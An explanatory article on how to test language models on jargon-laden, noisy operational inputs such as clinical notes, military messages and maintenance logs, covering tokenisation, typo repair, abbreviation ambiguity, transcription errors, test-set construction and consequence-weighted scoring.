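# Testing language models on the jargon and noisy inputs of clinics, armed forces and infrastructure

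## Operational text and how a language model reads it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or extract facts from them. Most tests of these models use clean, well-formed text, but much of what hospitals, armed forces and infrastructure operators would feed into them is much messier. Their staff type in abbreviations, misspell words, talk over engine noise and scan forms filled in by hand. An operational input is text, speech or a document as a working system receives it, before anyone has tidied it up.

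A doctor in an emergency department might type the following note. (It is invented, as are the military message and the maintenance entry after it.)

> 72F c/o SOB 2/7, hx MS. O/E diastolic murmur, creps both bases. ?HF. CXR, echo.

A 72-year-old woman reports two days of shortness of breath. She has a history of mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The doctor heard a murmur as the heart relaxed and filled, and crackles at the base of both lungs. The doctor suspects heart failure and wants a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart.

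> 2 X VEH HALTED MSR BLUE VIC GRID 482917 AS OF 0640Z. NFI. REQ ISR.

Two vehicles have stopped on main supply route Blue, near map reference 482917, as of 06:40 UTC. The sender has no further information and asks for surveillance of the spot.

> P204B tripped hi vib 0315. DE brg hot, u/s. c/o brg, swapped to A.

Pump 204B shut down automatically at 03:15 because it was vibrating too much. Its drive-end bearing was hot and is now unserviceable, so it needs replacing. Pump A has taken over.

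The difficulty comes from jargon and shorthand. Jargon is words and phrases with a specialised meaning within a trade. Some are terms the trade coined, and the rest are everyday words used in a special sense. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) gives the example of "tears", which in a medical record can mean ruptures in muscle. "Tripped" in the pump entry is another example. Shorthand is the abbreviations, acronyms and clipped phrases that save time in notes, logs and messages, and its meaning changes from one trade to the next. "C/o" means "complains of" in the doctor's note and "change out" in the pump entry. "U/s" means "unserviceable" when it describes a bearing, but in a hospital it would usually mean an ultrasound scan.

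The pump entry is, if anything, tidier than real ones. Bikaun, Hodkiewicz and Liu (2024) collected 12,000 maintenance entries from three Australian mining companies for *MaintNorm*. The entries average about five words, and one reads "Left cab aircon e/leakage flt" (left cabin air conditioner electrical leakage fault). Bikaun then rewrote the shorthand and misspellings in standard form (normalisation) and replaced equipment numbers, dates and the like with placeholders. The number of distinct words fell from 7,612 to 2,872, so well over half of the apparent vocabulary was variant forms and identifiers. Bikaun did the rewriting alone, and another engineer might have expanded some entries differently.

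### From characters to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into these tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers draw up the list. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a set size. For example, "t" and "h" might merge early into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". Frequent words therefore end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. A misspelling that is common enough in the sample, such as "teh", can also become a single token.

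Each token has a number, which points to a row of values that the model uses in its calculations, so a small typing error can change the input considerably. The tokeniser of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, represents "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". The numbers of those two pieces don't link them to "doctor", so the model has to have learned the connection. The same is true of a local abbreviation that was rare in the text used to build the token list.

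*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) uses the word "strawberry" to show that GPT-4's tokens for a word depend heavily on capitals, a preceding space and the surrounding punctuation, not just on spelling. Military messages are often written entirely in capitals, and maintenance entries also contain many needless ones. Bikaun removed needless capitals from about 30,000 of the 63,000 words in the mining entries. GPT-4's tokeniser also splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". By that rule, the time 0640 in the invented message would become "064" and "0".

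A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which recomputes the values that represent each token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, reconstructs a word from its pieces. In an early layer, an attention step (the part of a layer that moves information between positions) carries a faint signal from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. A second step then combines this signal with the last piece into something close to the representation of the whole word. Busigin and Pinter tested this by artificially splitting words that normally form a single token. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as for the intact word, such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently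 because it treated the final "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Their experiment leaves out words that the tokeniser always splits, which include most rare abbreviations. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined such words and concluded that models have a kind of inner lexicon that covers only some of them. An odd split does not necessarily do much harm by itself, though. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, lost only about 3% on each of two Chinese tests when it received the text character by character. A Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter, so this figure may understate the loss in English. Every character in those tests was also present and correct, whereas typing errors remove characters or introduce wrong ones, and the model then has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

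### Surface errors that context can repair

A surface error, as in "Pt seen by doctro", damages the form of an input but leaves enough intact to show what the writer meant. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle such errors in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word, so "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". Then they inserted random letters or digits into the words that mattered most. Two insertions turned the swan definition into "a youneg s5wan". They tested each model only on definitions it had answered correctly without the errors. With one insertion, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 (2024) still got 86% right, and the largest got 95%.

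Tsuji and colleagues also looked at which internal units became active. The early and late layers seemed to repair a typo from the neighbouring tokens, and the middle layers from the wider sentence. When the researchers switched off the units that responded most to typos, the smallest model's score on the clean definitions fell too, from 100% to 84%. The model therefore appears to repair typos with much the same mechanisms it uses to understand any sentence, rather than with a separate spell-checker. If so, a five-word log entry probably provides less context for repairing a typo than a paragraph would.

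A model can fail to repair an error that a person would hardly notice. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenisers. When they changed "the number of days in a week" to "the number of days in a weak", six of the models gave a wrong answer. "Weak" has its own token, so unfamiliar tokens did not cause the errors. These models had about a billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), far fewer than current commercial systems. When the researchers compared models of up to seven billion parameters, the larger ones coped better with typos and similar noise, which agrees with Tsuji and colleagues' findings, but hardly better with most other alterations.

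### Ambiguity that context has to settle

A correctly spelled term can still be ambiguous. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives the example of "PE", which in a medical record can stand for pulmonary embolism, pulmonary edema, peripheral edema or physical examination, among other things. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) uses the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory, a test set for this problem that holds 500 snippets from clinical notes for each of 75 acronyms with at least two meanings.

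In the invented note, "MS" could mean mitral stenosis or multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. Suppose that at one hospital 70% of uses mean multiple sclerosis and 30% mitral stenosis. Suppose also that the phrase "diastolic murmur" appears in 1% of the notes about multiple sclerosis and in 20% of those about mitral stenosis. Out of 1,000 notes with "MS", 700 are about multiple sclerosis, and 7 of these mention the murmur. The other 300 are about mitral stenosis, and 60 of them mention it. Of the 67 notes with a murmur, then, 60 are about mitral stenosis. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the same sum in one line:

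P(mitral stenosis | murmur) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.060 / 0.067 ≈ 0.90

The mention of a murmur alone raises the probability of mitral stenosis, the less common meaning, from 30% to about 90%. Someone who chose mitral stenosis whenever a note mentioned a murmur would still be wrong in 7 notes out of 67.

The answer also depends on where the note comes from. In a neurology clinic where 99% of uses of "MS" mean multiple sclerosis, the same murmur would raise the probability of mitral stenosis to only about 17%. A very rare meaning needs an extremely strong clue. *Do It Right!* describes a search for the Canadian Cardiovascular Society (CCS) score in records where "ccs" nearly always means cubic centimetres and fewer than 0.1% of mentions refer to the score. To raise the probability of the score even to 50%, a clue would have to be about a thousand times as common beside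 the score as beside the unit of volume.

All this is an idealisation. Training adjusts a language model's internal values to fit how words occur together in text, but the model keeps no table of meanings and frequencies and does not work through Bayes' rule. Its choices may be close to the ideal answer or far from it. Real notes also contain several clues that tend to occur together, so one cannot simply multiply their effects. "MS" also has more than two meanings. It can stand for magnesium sulfate or for the opioid morphine sulfate, and Pharmacist's Letter's *Clarify Ambiguous Abbreviations* warns that mistaking the first for the second could cause a deadly overdose.

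Developers commonly use fine-tuning or retrieval to add knowledge that a model lacks. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from one field or task. Retrieval finds relevant documents or examples, such as a hospital's own list of abbreviations or the patient's earlier letters, and adds them to the model's input. Neither is guaranteed to help. Keng and Sun found that a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) was worse than the general version at identifying whether a term in a note was jargon, with 53.1% correct against 58.8%.

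### Lost information

Suppose a patient tells a paramedic, "The chest pain started two hours ago," and a transcription program writes "two days ago". The transcribed sentence is grammatical, correctly spelled and medically plausible, so even a stronger model could not detect the error from the input alone. The correct time is available only from another source, perhaps the recording or the patient's memory.

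The size of an error has little to do with the damage it does. If the writer meant "two hours", then "two huors" looks worse than "two days" but does no damage. Optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which convert scanned pages into text, typically confuse the letter O with zero and the letter I with one. A dose of "1O mg" is easy to correct. But if the program turns "15 mg" into "75 mg", the line looks normal, and only someone who knows that no patient takes that much of the drug, or who checks the original page, will catch the error.

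Software can lose information by expanding an ambiguous abbreviation too early. In KevinMD's *the problem with abbreviations in the medical record* (2019), a physician describes a patient whose record from elsewhere listed morphine sulfate where it should have listed multiple sclerosis. The physician concluded that someone had typed "MS" and that the computer had expanded it wrongly. A careful reader might question "MS" in a record, but replacing it with "morphine sulfate" hides the ambiguity. The patient's history in the physician's own files supplied the correct diagnosis.

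### How a chain passes errors on

Many operational inputs pass through other software before they reach a language model. A microphone or scanner captures the signal, a transcription or OCR program turns it into text, and the model works on that text. An AI scribe, for example, records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note from the transcript. Each component typically receives only the output of the one before. A transcription program may have rated "hours" and "days" as almost equally likely, but if it passes on only the higher-rated word, the language model receives no indication that the choice was uncertain.

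The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If a patient speaks 1,000 words and the system's only error is to write "days" instead of "hours", the rate is 0.1%. A system that gets the time right but harmlessly leaves out ten "ums" has a rate of 1%, ten times as high.

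Jargon is especially vulnerable to transcription errors. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), which tested spoken questions about computer code, found that transcription programs often replaced code terms with similar-sounding ordinary words. These errors may be harder to notice than a garbled technical term, because an ordinary word may not look odd.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured how much of this damage a language model can undo. They turned 1,500 written Korean questions into synthetic speech, added noise and transcribed the result with OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 (2023). They then gave the transcripts to four language models from 2023 and 2024, each time with the passage that contained the answer. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about "the first dynasty". The models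 kept about 96% of their score on the original text when about 7% of characters were wrong, and about 67% when half were wrong. These shares were similar for all four models, although some scored much higher than others on the original text. Jung and Choi infer that transcription had removed information that a more capable model could not restore.

Adding a sentence to tell the models that the question might contain transcription errors changed the share of exactly correct answers by less than one percentage point for three models and lowered it by about 3.5 points for the fourth. A related model that processed the audio directly did better, especially in heavy noise, where it scored 0.63 against 0.52 on a measure of overlap with the right answer. It was already somewhat ahead on clean speech, so not all of that gap comes from skipping the transcript. The test also used a single synthetic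 voice, which is very different from a frightened patient's speech or a noisy radio transmission.

Transcription errors do not always matter this much, because some tasks do not depend on the misheard words. *Bagpiper* (2026) presents a model that writes a detailed description of a recording and then reasons from that description. Correcting the transcriptions in 333 speech examples raised its accuracy only from 72.4% to 73.0%. The corrections came from another transcription program, so some errors may have remained, but a more likely explanation for the small gain is that few of the questions depended on a misheard word.

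With retrieval, an error has another component to pass through. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) tested a system in which Whisper-large-v3 transcribed spoken questions before a document search and a language model processed them. It reports that searching in several steps amplified the transcription errors. One plausible reason is that each search builds on the results of the last, so a misheard name misdirects all the later searches. The researchers could attribute the loss in performance to transcription because they also ran the original written questions through the same search, with the same documents and the same model writing the answers.

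## Sampling real inputs and building a test set

A test on operational inputs starts with a statement of the model's task and the sources of its inputs. Suppose a water company wants a language model to read its pump logs and pick out the equipment number, the fault and the work required. The tester might write that operators type most entries on handheld devices during their rounds, planners type some at a desk, and older entries were scanned and converted to text by an OCR program. The statement should also cover anything else the model receives, such as a list of the company's pumps. Without such a statement, a tester can easily end up with a tidy spreadsheet from the planning department that looks nothing like what the model will receive in use.

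The tester then divides the inputs into strata, which are groups to sample and report separately. Common choices are the site, the shift, the device, the type of document, and the writer's trade and language background. Some of these features interact, as language and device do in Japanese typing. People usually enter the sound of a word and pick from the characters that the software offers, so a slip can produce a correctly written but wrong word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most research on typos concerns English and rarely covers errors of this kind.

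Four sites, three shifts and two devices make 24 combinations, and few organisations could sample them all properly. It is more practical to define strata by the one or two features that seem most likely to matter and record the others for every input, so that someone can look for differences later.

### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose contractors on the night shift write 5% of the pump entries, and the model reads 60% of theirs correctly and 97% of everyone else's. Its overall accuracy is

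0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9515,

or about 95%. A random sample of 400 entries would contain only about 20 from the contractors. The model would get about 12 of those 20 right on average, but in any one sample the number could easily be 8 or 16, so the tester would not know whether accuracy for this group was nearer 40% or 80%.

An upgrade could even make the model worse at reading the contractors' entries without anyone noticing. If a new version reads only 45% of those entries correctly but 98% of the others, overall accuracy rises slightly, to 95.35%.

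The solution is to sample each stratum separately, for example by drawing 200 entries from the contractors and 200 from everyone else. The plain average of those 400 results would be 78.5%, but that is not the accuracy on the real workload. To estimate overall accuracy, the tester has to weight the two results by each stratum's share of the workload, 5% and 95%.

Within each stratum, the sample should be drawn at random from the raw feed, before anyone has corrected or rejected entries. Entries that a supervisor sent back as unreadable belong in the sample if the model would receive them. The sampling period should be long enough to cover different staff and kinds of fault.

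### Describing the irregularities

People who know the trade then mark the irregularities in the sample and count them. *MaintNorm*, the collection of mining entries, is a good model for this step. Bikaun and colleagues drew the same number of entries at random from each company and counted the changes that put them into standard form. About 95% of the entries needed at least one correction or placeholder. Dividing the counts by the number of words from each company gives these rates:

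| Per 100 words | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words needing no change | 9 | 33 | 49 |
| Needless capitals removed | 66 | 42 | 35 |
| Missing letters added | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| Short form expanded into several words | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Swapped letters put back in order | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The noise that Bikaun and colleagues describe as consistent across the companies has the same kinds of irregularity at each one, but the rates differ a good deal. Company B's staff used about three times as many abbreviations for whole phrases as company A's, so a test set from company A would contain too few of them to show how a model would do at company B.

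A general-purpose typo generator would imitate these entries poorly, because about 80% of the letter corrections in the inventory added missing letters and fewer than 3% reordered swapped ones. Many of the additions complete words that the writer clipped on purpose, such as "eng" for "engine", and *MaintNorm* counts these together with accidental omissions. A tester would do better to separate the two, because staff repeat the same clipped forms, which a word list can expand, while accidental omissions vary.

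A count of corrections would leave out correctly spelled words that a model may misread, such as "tripped". The experts therefore also need to mark jargon, ambiguous terms and missing information.

### Writing the reference answers

The tester scores the model against reference answers, which are answers that experts have agreed are correct. Two experts should write these independently and without seeing any model's output. *MaintIE* (Bikaun, French and colleagues, 2024) describes how two experts labelled the equipment, faults and activities in 1,400 maintenance entries from several industries. They met for two hours a week to settle problems and improve their guidelines. The entries were about five words long, and labelling them took about 60 hours in all, or about two and a half minutes each.

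They kept only the 1,067 entries on which they agreed completely. That is reasonable for training examples, which need to be clean, but doing the same for a test set would discard almost a quarter of the inputs, probably including many of the hardest. (Some of the disagreements may have been trivial, since the experts had 224 categories to choose from.) A test set should keep the disputed entries. A third expert can settle some of them, and for others the reference can list every acceptable answer. If an entry supports no answer, the reference should be "not stated", and the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by leaving the field empty.

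The same team labelled another 7,000 entries much faster, at about 25 seconds each, by using only five broad categories and having one expert correct a model's labels. This is risky for a test because an expert working that fast may accept a wrong label because it looks plausible, and any model that makes the same mistake would then be marked correct.

Each stratum also needs experts who can judge it. For *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a panel of 14 clinicians, students and researchers from seven countries reviewed a stratified sample of medical questions. The sample left out the Chinese questions because some panelists could not read Chinese, so the review provides no evidence about their quality.

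The experts must also agree on whether to record what the writer meant or what was true. If an operator wrote "brg hot" and the repair report later listed a failed seal as the cause, the right answer is "hot bearing" for a model that extracts information from the log, but "failed seal" for one that has to diagnose the pump.

### Real records

Test inputs can come from real records, altered copies of existing inputs, or staged encounters and invented records. Only real records can show how often a model fails on an organisation's own inputs, because only they contain the true mixture of irregularities, topics and missing facts. But the truth behind a real record may be uncertain, since whoever wrote a three-year-old entry may have left or forgotten what it meant.

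Real records also make it hard to tell why a model fails. If it does worse on the contractors' entries than on the others, the cause might be more typos or stranger faults, since things that break at night get a hurried inspection. Comparing the two groups cannot separate these explanations.

One way round this is a paired test, in which an expert writes a clean version of each real entry and testers compare the model's answers on the two versions. *MaintNorm* consists of such pairs. The clean version may, however, contain information that the original lacks. If an expert expands "MS" to "mitral stenosis" after checking the patient's other letters, the model gets a fact that it could not have found in the original note. The expert should therefore work from exactly what the model receives and leave ambiguous terms unchanged.

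A tester who borrows a public collection should check how its text was processed. *MaintIE*, for example, labels entries that an expert had already standardized, so a model's score on them would not measure how well it handles shorthand.

### Altered copies

Testers can make an altered copy of a clean input with a known answer by changing it in a controlled way, such as adding typos, while keeping the correct answer the same. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference in the model's answers must come from the alteration or from the model's variation between runs. Altered copies cannot show how often such failures would happen in use, and they may contain errors that no person would make.

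Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to make typos more realistic. Their program replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters if different hands type them. A word's chance of getting a typo grows with the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get one as a four-letter word. The researchers asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. In English, participants judged 10.0 out of 15 sentences natural on average, against 4.8 for typos that ignored the keyboard. In Arabic, the method did no better than random typos.

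Zhao and colleagues also found that the models they tested, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families (2024 and 2025), handled the keyboard-based typos better than the random ones. They suggest that the models had seen similar errors in their training text. If so, a test with random typos would overstate how much real typos affect the models. Another option is to copy real errors. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) uses a dictionary of real misspellings, and an organisation could compile its own dictionary from the sample its experts marked.

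Testers should also use that sample to set the rate of each kind of irregularity. To imitate company B, a tester would capitalize about 42 words in every 100, clip or drop letters in about 21, and swap letters in one word out of every 200. An average rate is not enough if operators differ. If half of them misspell 2% of their words and the other half 18%, altering 10% of the words in every entry imitates neither group. A simple fix is to pick a real entry at random for each clean entry and copy the number and kinds of its irregularities.

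Testers who add noise with a program also need to count how many tokens it changed, because the share can differ widely from the rate they set. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked four models which of two people a passage supported, if either, and then altered the passages with typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, or all of these together. The program was set to 30% each time, but the share of tokens it changed ranged from 16% for punctuation to 47% for the combination. The researchers chose 30% as realistic partly because about a quarter of the words in students' text messages depart from standard spelling. That is reasonable for social media, but it would not justify the same rate for a discharge letter.

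### Single and combined alterations

Real entries usually contain several irregularities at once, so a test of typos alone may underestimate their combined effect. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) changed its answer on 4.3% of passages with missing punctuation, 10.6% with informal spelling, 10.7% with typos and 12.3% with all three. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) changed its answer on about 2% of passages in each case, so results from old or small models may not apply to current ones.

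Ryu and colleagues argue that combined alterations do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. These figures do not support that for Llama, whose separate effects add up to 25.6%, about twice the combined effect. The combined passages also had far more altered tokens, so some of the extra damage may come from the amount of noise. To find out whether the mixture itself matters, a tester would have to compare single and combined alterations that change the same number of words.

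In some cases, one would expect combined alterations to cause more trouble than single ones. In the doctor's note from the first section, the murmur is the clue to the meaning of "MS". A model might cope with "MS" if the word "murmur" is legible, and with a badly garbled "murmur" if the note spells out "mitral stenosis", but when both problems occur together, the clue is gone. It is worth running both kinds of test, because single alterations help identify which problem to fix first and combined ones give a better idea of how the model will perform in use.

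### Checking that the meaning survived

If an alteration changes the correct answer, the test will count a sensible response as an error. Synonyms are especially prone to this. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B (2024) to replace words in exam questions with synonyms but preserve technical terms. In their illustration, it still changed the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to a "ladder of necessities". Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). Some of that drop may be a real weakness, but some probably comes from terms that the rewriting destroyed. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), in which a model marked students' answers, also found that synonyms did the most harm. The model sometimes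 marked an answer wrong because a synonym had changed its meaning.

The first safeguard is a list of text that the program must not change. Inserting one letter turns "mg" into "mcg" and divides a dose by a thousand. Zhao and colleagues excluded all numbers, in digits or words, and *GAPS* (2025), a test of medical advice, rejects altered questions that change a clinical entity, a value or a qualifier. In a clinical or engineering test, the list should also include units, negations, "left" and "right", and equipment numbers. These exclusions make the test somewhat easier than real use, because people do mistype numbers. Those errors need a separate test, in which the right response may be to ask whether the figure is correct.

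Rules do not catch every loss of information. *GAPS*, for example, rewords a reduced eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, as "kidneys not great". No number has changed, but the new phrase is vaguer and could describe other kidney problems. As a second safeguard, an expert should answer the question from the altered copy alone. If the expert reaches the reference answer, the alteration has left enough information. If not, the tester should drop the copy or move it to a set where abstention is the correct response.

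One expert is not enough to check altered questions. For *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 197 altered medical questions. One thought the correct answer was clearly unchanged in 88.3% of cases, the other in only 61.9%. They disagreed even more about whether the altered text made sense, with one rejecting 5.6% of the questions and the other 26.9%. Their agreement was 0.25 on the first point and 0.18 on the second, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians never both thought that an answer had definitely changed, so most of the disputes were about borderline wording. Even so, a tester who kept only the questions that both considered unchanged would have lost about 40% of the set.

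### Tests in which the answer should change

A model that ignores the details of its input would do well on a test made up entirely of harmless alterations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, which guards against this by combining three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers, such as whether the model interprets "c/o brg" in a pump log as "change out the bearing". An invariance test makes a harmless change to the input, which should leave the answer the same. A directional test makes a change that should alter the answer in a particular way. If "P204B" becomes "P204A", for example, the model should report the other pump.

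Ribeiro and colleagues also use templates to write many cases quickly. The template "[pump] tripped [cause] [time]", with 20 pump numbers, 24 ways of writing the cause and 5 times, yields 2,400 entries. The language programs they tested are long obsolete, but they also ran a small user study of testers, in which people with the CheckList tool wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

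Invariance and directional tests compare one output with another, so they need no reference answers and take little work to build. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test, so these tests work best alongside cases with reference answers.

Good directional tests often change very little text. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes small defects to plant in clinical notes. One changes the heading of a current problem to "History of" that problem, and another adds a normal examination finding that nobody recorded. Such edits barely change scores based on word overlap, although they might lead a doctor to treat the patient differently. *EvalSense* (2026) uses a language model to write both kinds of variant, with one prompt for rephrasing a note without changing its medical meaning and another for making substantial changes to the patient's history.

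A program can produce many variants, but they remain versions of the same few cases. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) tested 100 altered versions of each of 20 or 30 clinical examples and did not treat the versions as independent patients. The 3,822 passages in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues came from only 42 questions, so the researchers repeated part of their analysis with one result per question.

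### Staged encounters and synthetic records

In a staged encounter, people act out a consultation or a radio exchange from a script. The tester can check a transcription against the script, and the recording can include real accents and background noise. But actors who know their lines tend to speak in turn and finish their sentences, so staged speech may be easier to transcribe than real speech.

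*Plant Memory* (2026) needed maintenance records for 18 machines, but the real ones were confidential, so it used a program to generate synthetic ones. The program imitated the abbreviations, remarks in a mixture of Hindi and English, and text cut off at 40 characters. It deliberately left the cause of many failures blank and mislabelled some jobs. It also planted patterns for the system to find, such as one elevator that fails at 2.2 times the normal rate, and stored the correct answers in a separate file. No set of real records has such a complete answer key. However, the program can only produce the kinds of noise that its developers thought of.

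*Using Context-Free Grammar to Generate Synthetic Technical Short Texts* describes an earlier approach that built entries from grammar rules. To get more variety, Lau, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a language model in *Generating Authentic Grounded Synthetic Maintenance Work Orders*. They turned the *MaintIE* labels into a network of facts, each linking two items, such as a component and a fault. They gave these facts to GPT-4o mini (2024) with some example entries, asked it to write work orders, and then added contractions, abbreviations and typos. Starting from known facts keeps the model from inventing faults that make no engineering sense, and it means each entry comes with a known answer.

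By their measures, the synthetic work orders were 86% as natural and 95% as correct as real ones. Maintenance experts who tried to tell real entries from synthetic ones were right only 51% of the time. The experts' judgments showed almost no agreement, which also suggests guessing, because experts who could spot a real difference would tend to pick out the same entries.

This is good evidence that individual entries look authentic, though an expert can judge little from a text of a few words. It does not show that the whole set has the right proportions of faults, abbreviations and ambiguous entries. If the facts come only from entries on which both *MaintIE* experts agreed, the difficult cases they set aside will be rare in the synthetic set too. It would also be useful to run the same model on real and synthetic entries and check whether it makes similar errors at similar rates.

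Longer texts are probably harder to imitate. In mathematics, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that three language models from 2024 and 2025 scored model-written reasoning as 2.5 to 3.5 times as predictable as human reasoning. If the same holds for clinical notes, synthetic notes would be unrealistically easy for a model to follow, even with typos added. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that can add typos, abbreviations and staff sign-offs, and that uses a model to check that each note contains the facts of the patient's case. This check helps keep the notes consistent with the answer key, but it does not make the writing realistic. Synthetic records are therefore good for finding faults and covering rare events, but they cannot establish how accurate a model will be on real records.

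### Secrecy and leaked test items

Confidentiality often determines which of these sources a tester can use. Replacing sensitive details with placeholders protects people and equipment, but it can remove the difficulty the test was meant to measure, since "replace &lt;id&gt;" contains no equipment number to misread. Before publishing *MaintNorm*, Bikaun and colleagues replaced each equipment number with an invented one that had the same pattern of letters, digits and capitals. They also rearranged the digits of other numbers, which could turn a 1,000-hour service into a 10-hour one, so this method would not suit a test in which the size of a number matters. If a test spans several records, the same pump or patient also needs to keep the same invented name throughout.

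Some records cannot be shared outside the organization even after such changes. A hospital or an armed force can then run the model on its own secure computers and release only the scores, the marking guidelines and a few invented examples. Outsiders cannot check the individual answers, so the guidelines and the results for each stratum need to be detailed.

Once a test set is published, later models may train on it. *MaintNorm* and *MaintIE* have been public since 2024. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight language models predicted how well various algorithms would perform on a dataset. Their predicted ranges contained the true result 17.7% of the time for well-known public datasets and 11.7% of the time for newly generated ones. The paper's explanation is that the models had partly memorized published results. However, the new datasets may also have been harder,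 and one of the eight models did better on them.

A leaked item is still unsafe to use after it has been altered. A model that has memorised the original answer may recognise the item despite the typos and repeat that answer, and so look robust. A directional test can expose this, because the model will give the old answer after the correct one has changed. It is safer to use records that the organisation wrote after the model's training data ends and has never published. If the model runs on an outside company's computers, the tester should also check whether the contract lets that company train on the data it receives.

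Test items can also leak into an organisation's own fine-tuning or retrieval data. Maintenance staff write "replace pump 1" one week and "replace pump 2" the next, so a random split puts near-copies of test entries in that data. Splitting by machine, patient or date reduces the overlap, and a search for near-duplicates can find what remains. For a clinical test, the tester should also remove from the retrieval system any document that postdates the test note, such as a discharge letter that states the diagnosis.

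## Scoring errors by their consequences and sizing the test

Suppose two models read the pump entry from the first section, and the reference answer is "Pump 204B, drive-end bearing hot, replace bearing". One model answers "Pump 204A, drive-end bearing hot, replace bearing" and matches six of the seven words. The other answers "Change the overheated DE bearing on 204B" and matches only two. The first answer scores much higher on word overlap, but it would send a technician to isolate the only pump still running.

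Average accuracy has the same weakness. If a model extracts eleven details from each entry, it loses one mark for a wrong pump number and ten for ten harmless differences in wording. A consequence-weighted score instead weights each error by the harm it could cause. Chang, Pham and colleagues built such a score for air traffic control in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) and checked it against controllers' judgments.

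### The air traffic control study

The researchers took 500 transcribed instructions from public recordings of controllers and pilots in the United States and Europe. The models received text, so the test doesn't cover errors in transcribing radio speech. Five controllers marked the actions in each instruction, such as a turn or a change of altitude, and the details a pilot needs to carry them out. In "climb to FL350 after RIVER", for example, FL350 is the altitude and "after RIVER" is a condition on when the pilot may start climbing.

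The weights are based on a survey of 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India, who rated from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misread various kinds of detail. The researchers divided the average ratings by the highest one and rounded the results to a few levels. Callsigns, altitudes and runways got a weight of 1.0, headings 0.8, conditions 0.5, and radio frequencies and speeds 0.4. The researchers chose a weight of 0.2 for the name of the controller's unit, which was not in the survey.

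A second test used 1,000 readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can check it. The researchers planted errors in 700 of them, such as "climb FL350" for "climb FL250". The other 300 were correct, though some contained an "uh" or an unusual number format. The model had to judge whether each readback was correct and, if not, rate the danger as high, critical or extreme.

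### Linear and geometric scores

For each action, let wᵢ be the weight of detail i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model recovered that detail and 0 if it did not. The linear score is the recovered share of the total weight:

L = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

With this score, several minor details can make up for a missing vital one. The geometric score averages logarithms instead, which makes that much harder:

G = exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

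The smoothing constant ε is 0.00001, and the formula needs it because zero has no logarithm. A recovered detail adds practically nothing to the sum, since ln(1.00001) is almost zero. A missed detail adds its weight times ln(0.00001), which equals −5 ln(10). If s is the missed share of the weight, the two scores therefore become

L = 1 − s and G ≈ 10^(−5s).

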